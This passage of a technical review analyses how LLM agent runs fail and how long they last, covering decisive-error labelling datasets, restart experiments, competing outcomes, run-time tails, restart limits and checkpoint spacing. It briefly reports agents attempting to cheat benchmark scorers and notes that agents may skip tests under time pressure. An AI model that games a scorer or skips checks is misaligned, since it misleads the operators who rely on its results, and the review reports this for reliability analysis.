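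Other researchers define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, assuming that everything afterwards also goes right. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) both use this rule. Taken literally, it can pick out a mistake that the agent later repaired, because correcting that mistake and making no further errors would also have led to success. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by excluding any error that the agent had repaired by the end.

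### How well people and models find the step

The 2025 paper introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. For *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators looked for the step that first led an agent to a plausible but wrong answer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRAVERSE, a dataset in which two annotators marked the first mistake in coding, terminal and science runs. For LongRCA Bench, 22 master's and doctoral students labelled 1,140 much longer runs, most of them on travel planning.

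| Dataset | Average length | People's agreement on the exact step | Exact step found by off-the-shelf models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 steps | no single figure | 14% |
| AgentHallu | 8 steps | 78% | 43% |
| TRAVERSE, coding | 28 steps | κ = 0.73 | 27% |
| TRAVERSE, terminal | 33 steps | κ = 0.73 | 32% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | 40% | 24% |

Here κ is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is unrelated to the Weibull shape parameter.

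The last column gives the best score on the full dataset in each dataset's own paper, for models with no special training in finding errors. The Who&When score dates from 2025, and later tests gave higher scores. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained to find errors, did better than off-the-shelf models on runs held back for testing. The rows also differ in their labelling rules and the models tested. AgentHallu is harder than its short runs suggest because it leaves out every run on which four AI models gave the same answer. LongRCA Bench allows a better comparison because it tested five existing methods on two datasets using the same model. The methods found the exact step in 30–36% of Who&When logs but only 3–13% of LongRCA runs. Length probably explains part of that drop, though the kinds of task also differed.

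People also disagree widely about long runs. When two LongRCA annotators labelled the same run, their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. They chose the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same agent, but 4% of the time when they blamed different agents, so much of the disagreement was about the cause. Zhao and colleagues report much better agreement, with κ between 0.78 and 0.94, but their annotators worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have made their labels more similar.

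Automated labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The tool in *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) found the decisive step in 54–57% of coding runs when that step lay near the middle, but in only 19–26% when it lay in the first fifth. It often chose a later step, where a flawed early plan first showed up in the code. An analyst who dated failures with such a tool would place too many of them late in the run and could wrongly report a rising hazard.

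### Restarting the agent from its own history

An analyst can also measure where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exact state of the agent's computer after a chosen step of a failed run, then let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that point. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from just before step 6, and none of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was only a file search, but it led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

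Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs by one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and 60 by a smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B, on a set of real software bugs called SWE-bench Verified. Each of the larger model's runs took about 331 continuations. The chance of success fell most sharply 28% of the way through the larger model's median run and 27% of the way through the smaller one's. For the larger model, the point of no return came a median of six steps later. From then on, they could be reasonably confident that the chance of success was below 15%.

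Only 17 of the larger model's 47 runs lost at least half of their chance of success in one drop. The other 30 lost it more gradually. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. For such runs, it is more accurate to report the failure as a range of steps than as a single step. The range could start at the last step where success was still likely and end at the point of no return.

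Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake in each of the 47 runs. At 66% of the steps the models chose, the measured chance of success did not drop. That figure is imprecise, because many estimates used only 16 continuations on each side of the step and could easily miss a drop of ten percentage points. But the models named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of their 188 answers, and there was no measured drop in 5 of the 10 tested cases labeled by a human annotator.

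Labels and restarts differ partly because a person reading a log compares each step with what a competent engineer would do, whereas restarts measure it against what this agent usually does. If the agent makes the same mistake on nearly every attempt at a task, its chance of success is already low before that step.

The restarts are also biased, because each continuation had only the steps left from the original limit of 100. When Shen and colleagues reran ten of the larger model's continuations with a full 100 steps, the sharpest drop stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and moved later in the other four. In all ten of the smaller model's runs, it moved later. A run can therefore appear unrecoverable before the agent has made a fatal mistake, because the agent has too few steps left to finish.

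### Runs that end in different ways

An analyst who knows when each failure happened also needs to know how many runs were still going at each step. A run can end because the agent succeeds, submits a wrong answer, gives up, falls into a loop or hits a limit. Statisticians call these competing outcomes, because a run that ends in one way can no longer end in another.

Suppose an agent makes 400 runs with a limit of 30 steps, and a program ends any run that it catches looping.

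| Steps | Running at start | Wrong answer | Gave up | Looped | Succeeded | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 400 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 200 |
| 11–20 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| 21–30 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 50 |

In each block of ten steps, 20% of the runs still going fail, so the hazard is constant. The limit then stops the last 50 runs at step 30. If an analyst counts those as ordinary failures, the final block has 70 failures out of 100 runs, and the hazard appears to jump from 20% to 70%. The limit causes this peak, so moving the limit to step 50 would move the peak too.

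The distortion can be large. About 66% of the smaller Qwen model's runs failed, and 48% hit the 100-step limit. If all the runs that hit the limit failed, 73% of the failed runs would appear at step 100 on a chart of when failed runs ended.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids the false peak by counting the 50 unfinished runs as still running until step 30 and then dropping them. It is unreliable if many of those runs were already stuck.

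The same method gives the wrong answer to a question such as "how many runs will submit a wrong answer by step 30?" An analyst who treats every other ending as censoring would calculate 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. That would be the share if runs could end only in a wrong answer. The actual share is 70 out of 400, or 17.5%, because many runs succeed or stop before they can submit one. The correct calculation, called the cumulative incidence, multiplies the share of runs still going at the start of each block by the rate of wrong answers in that block:

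(1 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.25 × 0.10) = 17.5%

For a customer who will never pay for more than 30 steps, the 50 stopped runs are failures, and the success rate is 210 out of 400, or 52.5%. But those runs are not evidence that the agent becomes more likely to fail near step 30. If an analyst studying lock-in finds from the log that a stopped run had locked in at step 12, they should record a failure at step 12 and date the other failures by lock-in as well. Dropping stopped runs, as Liu and colleagues did when they excluded runs ended by turn or token limits, removes them from the count of runs at risk at every earlier step.

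### A worked case: waiting for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which children choose between one sweet now and two later. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or claims the smaller reward, which ends the game. The survival curves show how long agents wait before claiming it. Claiming is a permitted move and not a task error, so someone planning a coding project can't use the curves as failure rates.

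The hazard is simple to calculate because claiming the reward is the only way to leave a run early, and no valid run is censored before the end. Bogdanov and colleagues report that agents claimed the reward in 17.6% of runs, including 6.2% of all runs in which they claimed it at the first opportunity. The later claims imply an average hazard of about 0.7% per step, so the pooled hazard drops by a factor of nine after the first opportunity.

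Much of that drop probably comes from mixing very different runs, as when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made 4,545 of the classified claims, and GPT-4o-mini made only 15. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied its odds of claiming at any given step by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, the hazard rose again in the last few steps, but the pooled curve stays low to the end.

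To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a discrete-time hazard model:

ln( hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t)) ) = αₜ + Xᵢβ

Here hᵢ(t) is the chance that run i claims at step t if it hasn't done so already, αₜ is a baseline for that step, and Xᵢ lists the model and the experimental conditions. Each run supplies one row of data per step until it claims or reaches the end, and an ordinary logistic regression on these rows estimates the remaining terms. For coding runs, the outcome in each row could be "continued", "succeeded", "wrong answer" or "gave up". The regression adjusts only for recorded differences, so unrecorded differences in task difficulty can still make the hazard appear to fall.

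One of the summary figures published by Bogdanov and colleagues cannot be right. They give a median of about 17 steps for the runs that claimed, but they also report that the average run lasted 16.47 steps and that 82% of runs waited to the end. Together, those last two figures imply that the runs that claimed averaged fewer than five steps.

### Early or late?

Decisive errors come early in the coding logs, at about step 7 in failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. They also come early in the restart experiments, a little over a quarter of the way through. They come later in LongRCA Bench. Its runs have a median of 145 steps, and a median of 48 steps follow the decisive error, so the error comes roughly two-thirds of the way through a typical run.

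These fractions depend heavily on what the agent does after it has failed. Zhao and colleagues found that agents that gave up after lock-in stopped within a median of two steps, while those that kept repairing the wrong problem went on for 21. If both kinds of run locked in at step 12, the failure would come 86% of the way through the first and 36% of the way through the second. A higher step limit would also make failures look earlier, because stuck agents could run longer. The fractions also depend on how steps are counted. In one LongRCA log, a single model output counts as five steps because it contains five tool calls.

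The step number of a failure, unlike its fraction of the run, doesn't depend on what the agent does afterward, but early failures still don't imply a falling hazard. Suppose every task takes 27 steps and the agent has a constant 5% chance of a fatal error at each one. It fails 75% of the time, and half of those failures happen by step 10, because fewer runs are left to fail later. The observed median of step 7 is only slightly earlier. Calculating the real hazard would require including the successful runs, which were also at risk until they finished.

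Mistakes overall are more common late in runs, but many of them are consequences of earlier ones. In TRAVERSE's coding runs, Rahman and colleagues found that 3% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40% after a wrong one. Across coding and terminal runs, the share of mistakes that did not stem from earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Counting all mistakes would therefore exaggerate any rise in the hazard.

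Many failed runs have no failure point. The larger Qwen model failed all eight attempts at 28 of its 150 tasks, and those attempts account for about 58% of its failed runs. Shen and colleagues left these tasks out of the restart experiments because success was unlikely from the start. Their finding that runs fail early therefore applies only to tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

Given these limits, the coding logs fit better with long tasks being harder from the first steps than with agents mostly failing late in a run, an idea they support only weakly. Harder first steps could also explain why Zhao's estimates of k from METR's data were above 1. A direct test would compare the hazard over the first ten steps of short and long tasks of the same kind, including successful runs.

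## Measuring run times and setting time limits

The cost of running an agent depends largely on how long its runs last. Run time has to be measured separately from when the agent fails, because some agents stop soon after a fatal mistake and others continue for many steps. The best time limit depends on the tail of the run-time distribution.

### What to count as a run

A benchmark run begins with the task and ends when the agent answers or reaches a limit. In ordinary use, a person may make several requests in one session, sometimes many hours apart. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in *TraceLab*, from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They define a request as everything from a user's message to the agent's final answer, which is the closest equivalent to a benchmark run.

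| Quantity | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 38 s | 4.3 min | 44 min |
| Time a session stays open | 5.1 min | 8.2 h | 207 h |
| Tool calls per session | 25 | 101 | 1,438 |
| Cost per session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $178 |

Sessions stay open for so long mainly because people are away, and waiting for them took up 92% of all session time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in one day's records of another coding agent, where the median session was active for only 20% of the time it was open. Session times therefore depend more on developers' habits than on agents.

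Counting messages can instead make runs look shorter than they are. In the OpenClaw assistant sessions that *TraceDance* (2026) describes, users wrote only 31% of the messages the model received under the user's name. The surrounding software wrote the rest, including reminders and scheduled wake-up signals. An analyst who starts a new run at every such message would split one long autonomous run into many short ones and miss the longest runs.

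Even the time for a single request depends on the tools and the server's load as well as the agent. Tools accounted for about 60% of request time in Zhu and colleagues' data, and calls lasting over a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. When Chang and colleagues had a server process four requests together instead of one, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds. The same run could therefore finish within a one-hour limit on one day and exceed it on another.

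### How long deployed agents work

Request times in Zhu and colleagues' data are far too spread out to be exponential. An exponential distribution with the same median, 38 seconds, would have a 99th percentile of 4.2 minutes, but the observed 99th percentile is 44 minutes. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of time follows a bell curve, fits better. The observed 90th percentile (6.4 minutes) and the 99th both imply that σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of time, is about 1.8. But a lognormal with that σ and the same median has a mean of only 3.3 minutes, compared with the actual 4.3, so the longest requests probably take even more time than it predicts.

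Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds. A turn, roughly one request, runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. In early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile was just over 45 minutes. Turns that long were therefore about ten times as common among Zhu and colleagues' developers, who were recording their own research work, as among Claude Code users in general. A lognormal through the Claude Code median and 99.9th percentile has a σ of about 1.3.

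The 99.9th percentile run time had nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in late September, while almost every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it. Because the figure depends so much on who is using the product, it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

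Users also interrupt some of the longest turns, which would otherwise have run even longer. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, the reason was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Other recent data suggest that users are making more ambitious requests, but not that a large share of the work runs unattended. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task worth over eight hours of expert work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Those hours are an expert's time, so the rise doesn't show that the agent ran for longer. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Sundays accounted for 6.3% of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025.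 If runs lasting several days used most of the tokens, Sunday's share would be closer to one-seventh, or 14%.

### Loops and other extreme runs

Chang and colleagues measured ten applications, from answering questions about documents to machine-learning research, and found that runs took from seconds to several hours. They call the run times heavy-tailed based on a plot, but they did not fit a distribution. Much of that range comes from comparing different kinds of work. A research agent that spends 90% of its time running experiments will take longer than a document search, even if neither kind of work has heavy-tailed run times.

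In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) counted the turns agents took on five benchmarks. A turn is one exchange in which the agent calls tools and receives the results. Most combinations of model and benchmark averaged 12 to 62 turns, but the longest run, by Google's Gemma model on a set of data-analysis tasks, took 786. Gemma averaged 109 turns on those tasks with its reasoning mode off (standard deviation 179) and 18 with it on (standard deviation 15).

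The cause was a loop of failed edits. Without reasoning, Gemma tried to edit files 2,757 times on these tasks, and 95% of the attempts failed. Yuan and colleagues' comparison shows that most of the tail on this benchmark came from this one fault in one configuration, although they cite averages and maximums to describe agent runs as long-tailed. With reasoning on, the standard deviation of the turn counts was slightly below the mean, so the counts were slightly less spread out than an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

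Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much longer tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 software projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each project, for 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded more than 30% of the time. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the mean was 27.2 million. The largest run used 877 million, about 2.5% of the tokens used across all runs.

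The maximum alone doesn't show that the tail is a power law. A lognormal with the same median and mean has a σ of 1.6, and the largest of 1,300 draws from it would typically exceed a billion. An exponential with the same mean would produce a maximum of around 210 million, so it fits these runs poorly when they are taken together.

Token counts also exaggerate differences in how much work agents do. An agent usually rereads the whole conversation at every step, and only 0.5% of the tokens in SWE-Marathon were text that a model wrote. If each step adds the same amount of text, a run with ten times as many steps uses about 100 times as many tokens. If step counts are lognormal, token counts then have about twice the σ. Token use grows more slowly once the agent starts replacing old text with summaries. It also depends on the scaffold. The median for GPT-5.5 was 0.4 million tokens with one scaffold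 and 4.8 million with another.

Runs that used more tokens were no more successful. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, and 11.3% of those in the lowest fifth passed, compared with 8.3% in the highest. With about 260 runs in each group, that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it is weak evidence that longer runs do worse. The comparison also mixes different models and scaffolds.

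Repetition is a clearer warning sign. In one run, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% among runs with the least consecutive repetition to 3.2% among those with the most. Repetition may not cause the failures, since an agent on a task it can't do has more opportunity to repeat itself, but it is easy to detect without judging the agent's work.

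Loops can make a few runs much longer while leaving the typical run unchanged. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the information that agents received, for example by removing a detail from the request or misdescribing a tool, and compared each altered run with a run on the original task. The median ratios for tool calls, turns and tokens were all between 0.82 and 1.11. But when they gave agents wrong information or changed the earlier conversation, the mean ratio for input tokens was close to 2, with a standard deviation of about 6. A few very long runs could produce these figures. For example, if 2 of 72 runs used 37 times as many tokens as the original run and the other 70 used the same number, the mean ratio would be 2 and the standard deviation 5.9.

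Xu and colleagues attribute the spread to a few loop-like runs. However, an average of ratios can be large even if the alterations do nothing, because sometimes the original run is unusually short. If both run lengths came from the same exponential distribution, the median ratio would be 1 and the mean infinite. Comparing total token use avoids this problem. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after the alterations, while the median hardly changed. That average is also uncertain, because the model succeeded on only 16 of the 25 original tasks in one of the two benchmarks, and a sample that small can easily miss a rare long run.

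### A lognormal example

Suppose an agent's run times are lognormal with a median of 10 minutes and a σ of 1.5, which lies between the two rough estimates for deployed agents. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), or 31 minutes. The share of total time used by the longest 1% of runs is

Φ(σ − 2.33) = Φ(−0.83) = 20%

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and 2.33 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 1% of the time. The table compares this agent with one whose run times are exponential with the same mean.

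| | Lognormal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 min | 21 min |
| Mean | 31 min | 31 min |
| 99th percentile | 5.5 h | 2.4 h |
| Time used by the longest 10% of runs | 59% | 33% |
| Time used by the longest 1% | 20% | 6% |

The mean is also harder to measure for the lognormal agent. After 100 runs, its standard error is about 29% of the mean, compared with 10% for the exponential agent. The lognormal agent needs about 850 runs to reach 10%. A pilot of 20 runs would probably include none from the longest 1%, and a budget based on it would probably be too low.

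### How mixed stopping chances make a power law

One way to get a tail even heavier than a lognormal's is to mix runs that have different chances of stopping. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives the argument for the length of a single model response. A response ends when the model produces a special end token. Suppose the chance of this is p at every token of a given response but varies from one response to another. The chance that a response exceeds n tokens is then the average

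P(L > n) = ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

where f is the density of p across responses. For each response, the chance of lasting longer falls exponentially with n. But when n is large, nearly all the surviving responses have a very small p, so only the shape of f near zero matters. If f(p) is close to c · p^(α−1) there, replacing (1 − p)ⁿ by e^(−pn) gives

P(L > n) ≈ c · Γ(α) / n^α

where Γ is the gamma function. This is a power law. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the formula gives exactly 1/(n + 1). About 1% of responses exceed 100 tokens, 0.1% exceed 1,000, and the theoretical mean is infinite. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument about mixed task difficulty, with the chance of stopping in place of the chance of failing.

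The power law requires values of p arbitrarily close to zero. If p is never below one in 1,000, the tail eventually becomes exponential. The paper justifies its assumption with the example of a model that is very unlikely to stop between the opening and closing brackets of a data structure. But the chance of stopping rises again once the bracket closes, so the example doesn't show that some responses have a tiny p throughout. For agents, run lengths can't follow a power law if a rule gives every run at least some fixed, nonzero chance of ending at each step.

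The same paper tested distributions against data from single responses, not agent runs. It generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then checked each fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. An exponential passed for 11% of prompts, a Weibull for 19% and a lognormal for 60%. A log-t, which replaces the lognormal's bell curve with a fatter-tailed one, passed for 93%.

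Response lengths differed modestly from an exponential distribution. The longest 10% of responses contained 36% of the text, compared with 33% for an exponential. The log-t tail falls more slowly than any power law, so the best-fitting curve is inconsistent with the paper's theorem about extremely long responses. A hundred responses per prompt are too few to show which is right.

### How to test a tail

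The usual first step is a survival plot, which shows the share of runs longer than x against x on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line, an exponential bends down sharply, and a lognormal bends down gently. In the lognormal example, 50% of runs exceed 10 minutes, 6.2% exceed 100 minutes and 0.11% exceed 1,000 minutes. The share falls by a factor of 8 over the first tenfold increase and 58 over the second, whereas under a power law it would fall by the same factor each time. But in a sample of 1,000 runs, only about one would last beyond 1,000 minutes, so the plot could look almost straight over the part that matters most.

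Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out the standard remedy in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). The analyst chooses a threshold m, above which the power law might hold, by finding the value at which the fitted and observed curves agree best. If n runs exceed m, the estimated exponent of the survival curve is

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / m)

where the xᵢ are the lengths of those runs. The analyst then simulates many datasets from the fitted curve, refits each one and counts how often the fit is worse than for the real data. Refitting matters because a curve fitted to the same data it is tested on passes an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test too easily. Finally, the analyst compares the likelihood of the power law with that of a lognormal and an exponential over the same range. A power law can pass the simulation test even when a lognormal fits just as well.

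Time limits censor run times, just as they censor failure times. In the lognormal example, a one-hour limit stops 12% of runs. The true average is 31 minutes, but deleting the stopped runs gives an average of 13 minutes, and recording them as one-hour runs gives 19. In the formula for α, the sum should include stopped runs at their cutoff times, but n should count only the runs that ended naturally. This correction doesn't work for runs stopped by impatient users or by programs that look for loops, because both tend to stop runs that are stuck.

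No correction can show what happens beyond the highest time limit. Desai and colleagues stopped runs after 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task, and timeouts made up 31% of the failures they classified. Treating every run as if it had ended naturally would understate the tail of their token counts.

Even with these problems fixed, the data would still mix different tasks. Zhu and colleagues call coding sessions heavy-tailed because a few very long ones dominate. That fairly describes the percentiles, but a mixture of trivial and enormous requests would look the same even if every request took a predictable time. An operator choosing a time limit needs to know how much run times vary on the *same* task.

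### When to stop and start again

A run that has already lasted a long time may still be far from finishing. In the lognormal example, a run still going after 10 minutes needs another 47 minutes on average, while a new run would take 31. If the run is long because of bad luck, such as a poor early choice of approach, it would be better to stop and start again.

Suppose an operator stops each attempt at time c, discards its work and starts a new one. Let T be the time an attempt would take without a limit, and let V be the expected total time to finish. The first attempt takes min(T, c) and fails to finish with probability P(T > c), in which case the operator is back at the beginning:

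V = E[min(T, c)] + P(T > c) · V

Solving for V gives

V = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c)

With a 10-minute limit, half of the attempts finish. Attempts take 7.06 minutes on average, including those cut off, so the expected total time until one finishes is 7.06 / 0.5, or about 14 minutes. The last column of the table adds five minutes to every attempt for setup, such as installing software.

| Limit per attempt | Attempts that finish | Expected total | With 5 min of set-up |
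|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 6% | 16 min | 96 min |
| 3.5 min | 24% | 13 min | 33 min |
| 10 min | 50% | 14 min | 24 min |
| 30 min | 77% | 18 min | 24 min |
| 2 h | 95% | 24 min | 30 min |
| None | 100% | 31 min | 36 min |

Without set-up time, the best limit is about 3.5 minutes, but 10 minutes is nearly as good. With set-up time, the best limit is about 15 minutes, and a very short limit is worse than no limit. An operator who is unsure of the distribution should therefore set the limit somewhat too long rather than too short.

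If an agent's run times are exponentially distributed, restarting it doesn't reduce the expected time to finish. The expected time per attempt is the mean run time multiplied by P(T ≤ c), and V divides this by P(T ≤ c), so V equals the mean for every limit c. If runs become more likely to finish as they go on, restarting increases the expected time.

The theory of setting time limits comes from work on search algorithms. In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman studied programs that always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time to find it. They proved that when the distribution of run times is known, the best policy is to restart the program whenever it reaches a fixed time limit, using the same limit for every run. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues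 ran a program on the same puzzle many times with different random choices. They found that its run times had very heavy tails and that frequent restarts removed the extreme runs. These results apply directly to an agent only if each new attempt is independent of the earlier ones and someone can check the answer.

### When the task causes the length

Suppose half of an agent's tasks always take 5 minutes and the other half always take 50, for an average of 27.5 minutes. With a 10-minute limit, the agent would never finish any of the 50-minute tasks. But putting the pooled times into the formula gives 7.5 / 0.5, or 15 minutes, which wrongly suggests a large saving. The formula assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of being quick as the first one, but a new attempt at a 50-minute task would also take 50 minutes.

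Run times vary between tasks and between runs of the same task, but only variation between runs of the same task can make restarting worthwhile. If those runs have lognormal times and restarting has no set-up cost, the saving depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of run time within a task. The best time limit saves 59% of the expected time when σ is 1.5, 11% when it is 1, and almost nothing when it is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, stopping and restarting every attempt that reaches the task's median time increases the expected total time by half. An operator can estimate σ by running each task in a sample several times and measuring how much the logarithms of its run times vary around their average for that task.

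The benchmark evidence on agents is therefore mixed. Restarting the loop-like runs might help if the loops were bad luck, but Xu and colleagues ran each model only once on each version of a task, so we can't tell whether a second attempt would have looped too. Gemma's failed edits look like a persistent fault, so turning on reasoning would probably help more than retrying in the same mode. Desai and colleagues ran every combination five times on each project, which is enough to estimate roughly how much of the spread is due to luck.

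A timeout is evidence that the agent will rarely finish the task within the limit. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of finishing within the limit on half of its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half, the slow ones. After one timeout, the chance that the task is a slow one rises from 50% to 83%, and after two it reaches 96%. A third attempt with the same limit makes little sense, so the operator should raise the limit, change the agent or pass the task to a person. The operator should also cap the total number of attempts, because the agent can't complete some tasks.

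Luby and colleagues proposed a sequence of time limits for operators who know nothing about the run-time distribution, and proved that its expected time is never worse than the best policy's by more than roughly a logarithmic factor. The limits are in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, and so on, which allows many short attempts and eventually long ones. This can still be slow. With a unit of five minutes, a task that always takes 50 minutes would finish only after 370, compared with 125 if the limit doubled after every timeout. However, if half of all attempts at a five-minute task loop forever, the expected time under doubling is infinite, because each successive timeout is half as likely but twice as long. A fixed five-minute limit would take 10 minutes on average.

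### Choosing a limit in practice

A time limit also changes which answers the operator receives. Suppose that in the lognormal example, runs that finish within 10 minutes are right 60% of the time and slower runs are right 90% of the time. Without a limit, 75% of answers are right. With a 10-minute limit, only the faster runs return answers, so 60% are right. If a reliable test catches the wrong answers and the agent tries again, the limit still saves time, because the expected time per correct answer falls from 41 minutes to 24. If the errors go undetected, the operator gets faster but less accurate answers. This is a real risk for long tasks, since 8% of the failures that Desai and colleagues classified came from agents that stopped too early and another 15% from attempts to cheat the scorer.

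The operator can often compare time limits without new runs. If old logs record when each run finished and whether its answer was correct, the operator can use them to work out the results under any shorter limit. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under that limit. An agent told it has two hours, for example, may skip tests to finish on time. Desai and colleagues did not tell agents their time limits, so their logs are suitable.

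A run can have several limits, each for a different problem. A token limit controls the bill, and an elapsed-time limit matters when someone is waiting for the answer. Time the agent spends waiting for a person should count towards neither. A limit on repeated actions can catch a loop long before the other two, but it needs exceptions. Codex, for example, often calls the same tool repeatedly while it waits for a command to finish, and Zhu and colleagues counted about 61,000 timed calls to that tool. A limit on repeated *failed* calls would have caught Gemma's edits without stopping an agent that is waiting for a slow test.

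Discarding a whole run becomes harder to justify as runs get longer. A six-hour run may contain five hours of sound work, and Chang and colleagues warn that simply retrying after a server failure becomes prohibitively expensive at such lengths. The formula for V assumes that nothing survives a restart, so an operator who can resume from saved work should weigh continuing against going back to the last good state.

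## Placing checkpoints and verifying them

A checkpoint is a saved state from which an agent can resume, so it need not start over after a failure late in a run. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost when something goes wrong. Supercomputer operators have faced this trade-off for half a century, and their formulas also apply to agents if crashes are treated separately from silent errors.

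A crash stops the program, so the operator knows to return to the last checkpoint, which is sound because a crashed program can't save anything. After a silent error, the agent keeps working, and the next checkpoint saves the mistake along with the work. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, it made the decisive error at step 2, but Git first reported an error at step 23. If GPT-5 had saved its state every five steps, it would have had four checkpoints by then, all made after the decisive error.

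*Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) proposes checking the work just before saving each checkpoint. If the check passes, the checkpoint is saved as verified. If it fails, the operator goes back to the previous checkpoint, which has already passed. Without these checks, an operator with many old checkpoints can't tell which is the last good one, because they don't know when the error happened.

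### How far apart to save

Let W be the working time between saves, C the time a save takes, and λ the rate of crashes. Saving adds C/W to each hour of work. A crash comes halfway between two saves on average, so it destroys W/2 of work, and crashes add λW/2. The total is smallest when the two costs are equal:

C/W = λW/2, so W = √(2C/λ)

Young published this formula in 1974 and Daly later refined it. It holds when saving and recovery take much less time than the average gap between crashes.

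For silent errors, each save also needs a check that takes time V. The check finds an error only at the end of the interval, so the agent loses all of W instead of half:

(V + C)/W = λW, so W = √((V + C)/λ)

If errors come once every four hours on average and the overhead per interval is three minutes, the best spacing between checkpoints is 38 minutes for crashes and 27 minutes for silent errors. The best spacing grows with the square root of the average time between errors, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors can work twice as long between checks.

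The rate λ must be measured in the agent's running time, as V and C are. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours in human time and works five times as fast as a person. Its half-life is then two hours of running time, which means one error every 2.9 hours on average.

### An eight-hour job

Suppose a job needs eight hours of work, the agent makes one silent error every four hours on average, a check takes two minutes and a save takes one. The expected time to complete one interval, including repeats, is

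e^(λW) · (W + V) + (e^(λW) − 1) · R + C

where R is the time needed to restore a checkpoint and e^(λW) is the average number of attempts. The table ignores R, which would add only a few minutes at the best spacing.

| Work between checks | Intervals | Success per attempt | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 96 | 98% | 13.0 h |
| 10 min | 48 | 96% | 10.8 h |
| 27 min | 18 | 89% | 9.9 h |
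| 1 h | 8 | 78% | 10.7 h |
| 2 h | 4 | 61% | 13.5 h |
| 4 h | 2 | 37% | 22.0 h |
| 8 h (only at the end) | 1 | 13.5% | 59 h |

The job takes about ten hours with a check every 27 minutes. With a single check at the end, it takes about 59 hours, because the agent needs more than seven attempts on average. An agent that saved its work but never checked it would finish in a little over eight hours, but its result would be wrong 86.5% of the time.

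A run with checkpoints anywhere from 10 minutes to an hour apart takes less than an hour longer than one with the best spacing. Operators can therefore choose a spacing from a rough estimate of the agent's error rate, which they rarely know to within a factor of two.

The calculation makes four assumptions that are doubtful for agents: errors come at a constant rate, the check catches every error and never rejects good work, going back to a checkpoint undoes everything done since, and each retry has the same, independent chance of success.

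### When the error rate changes

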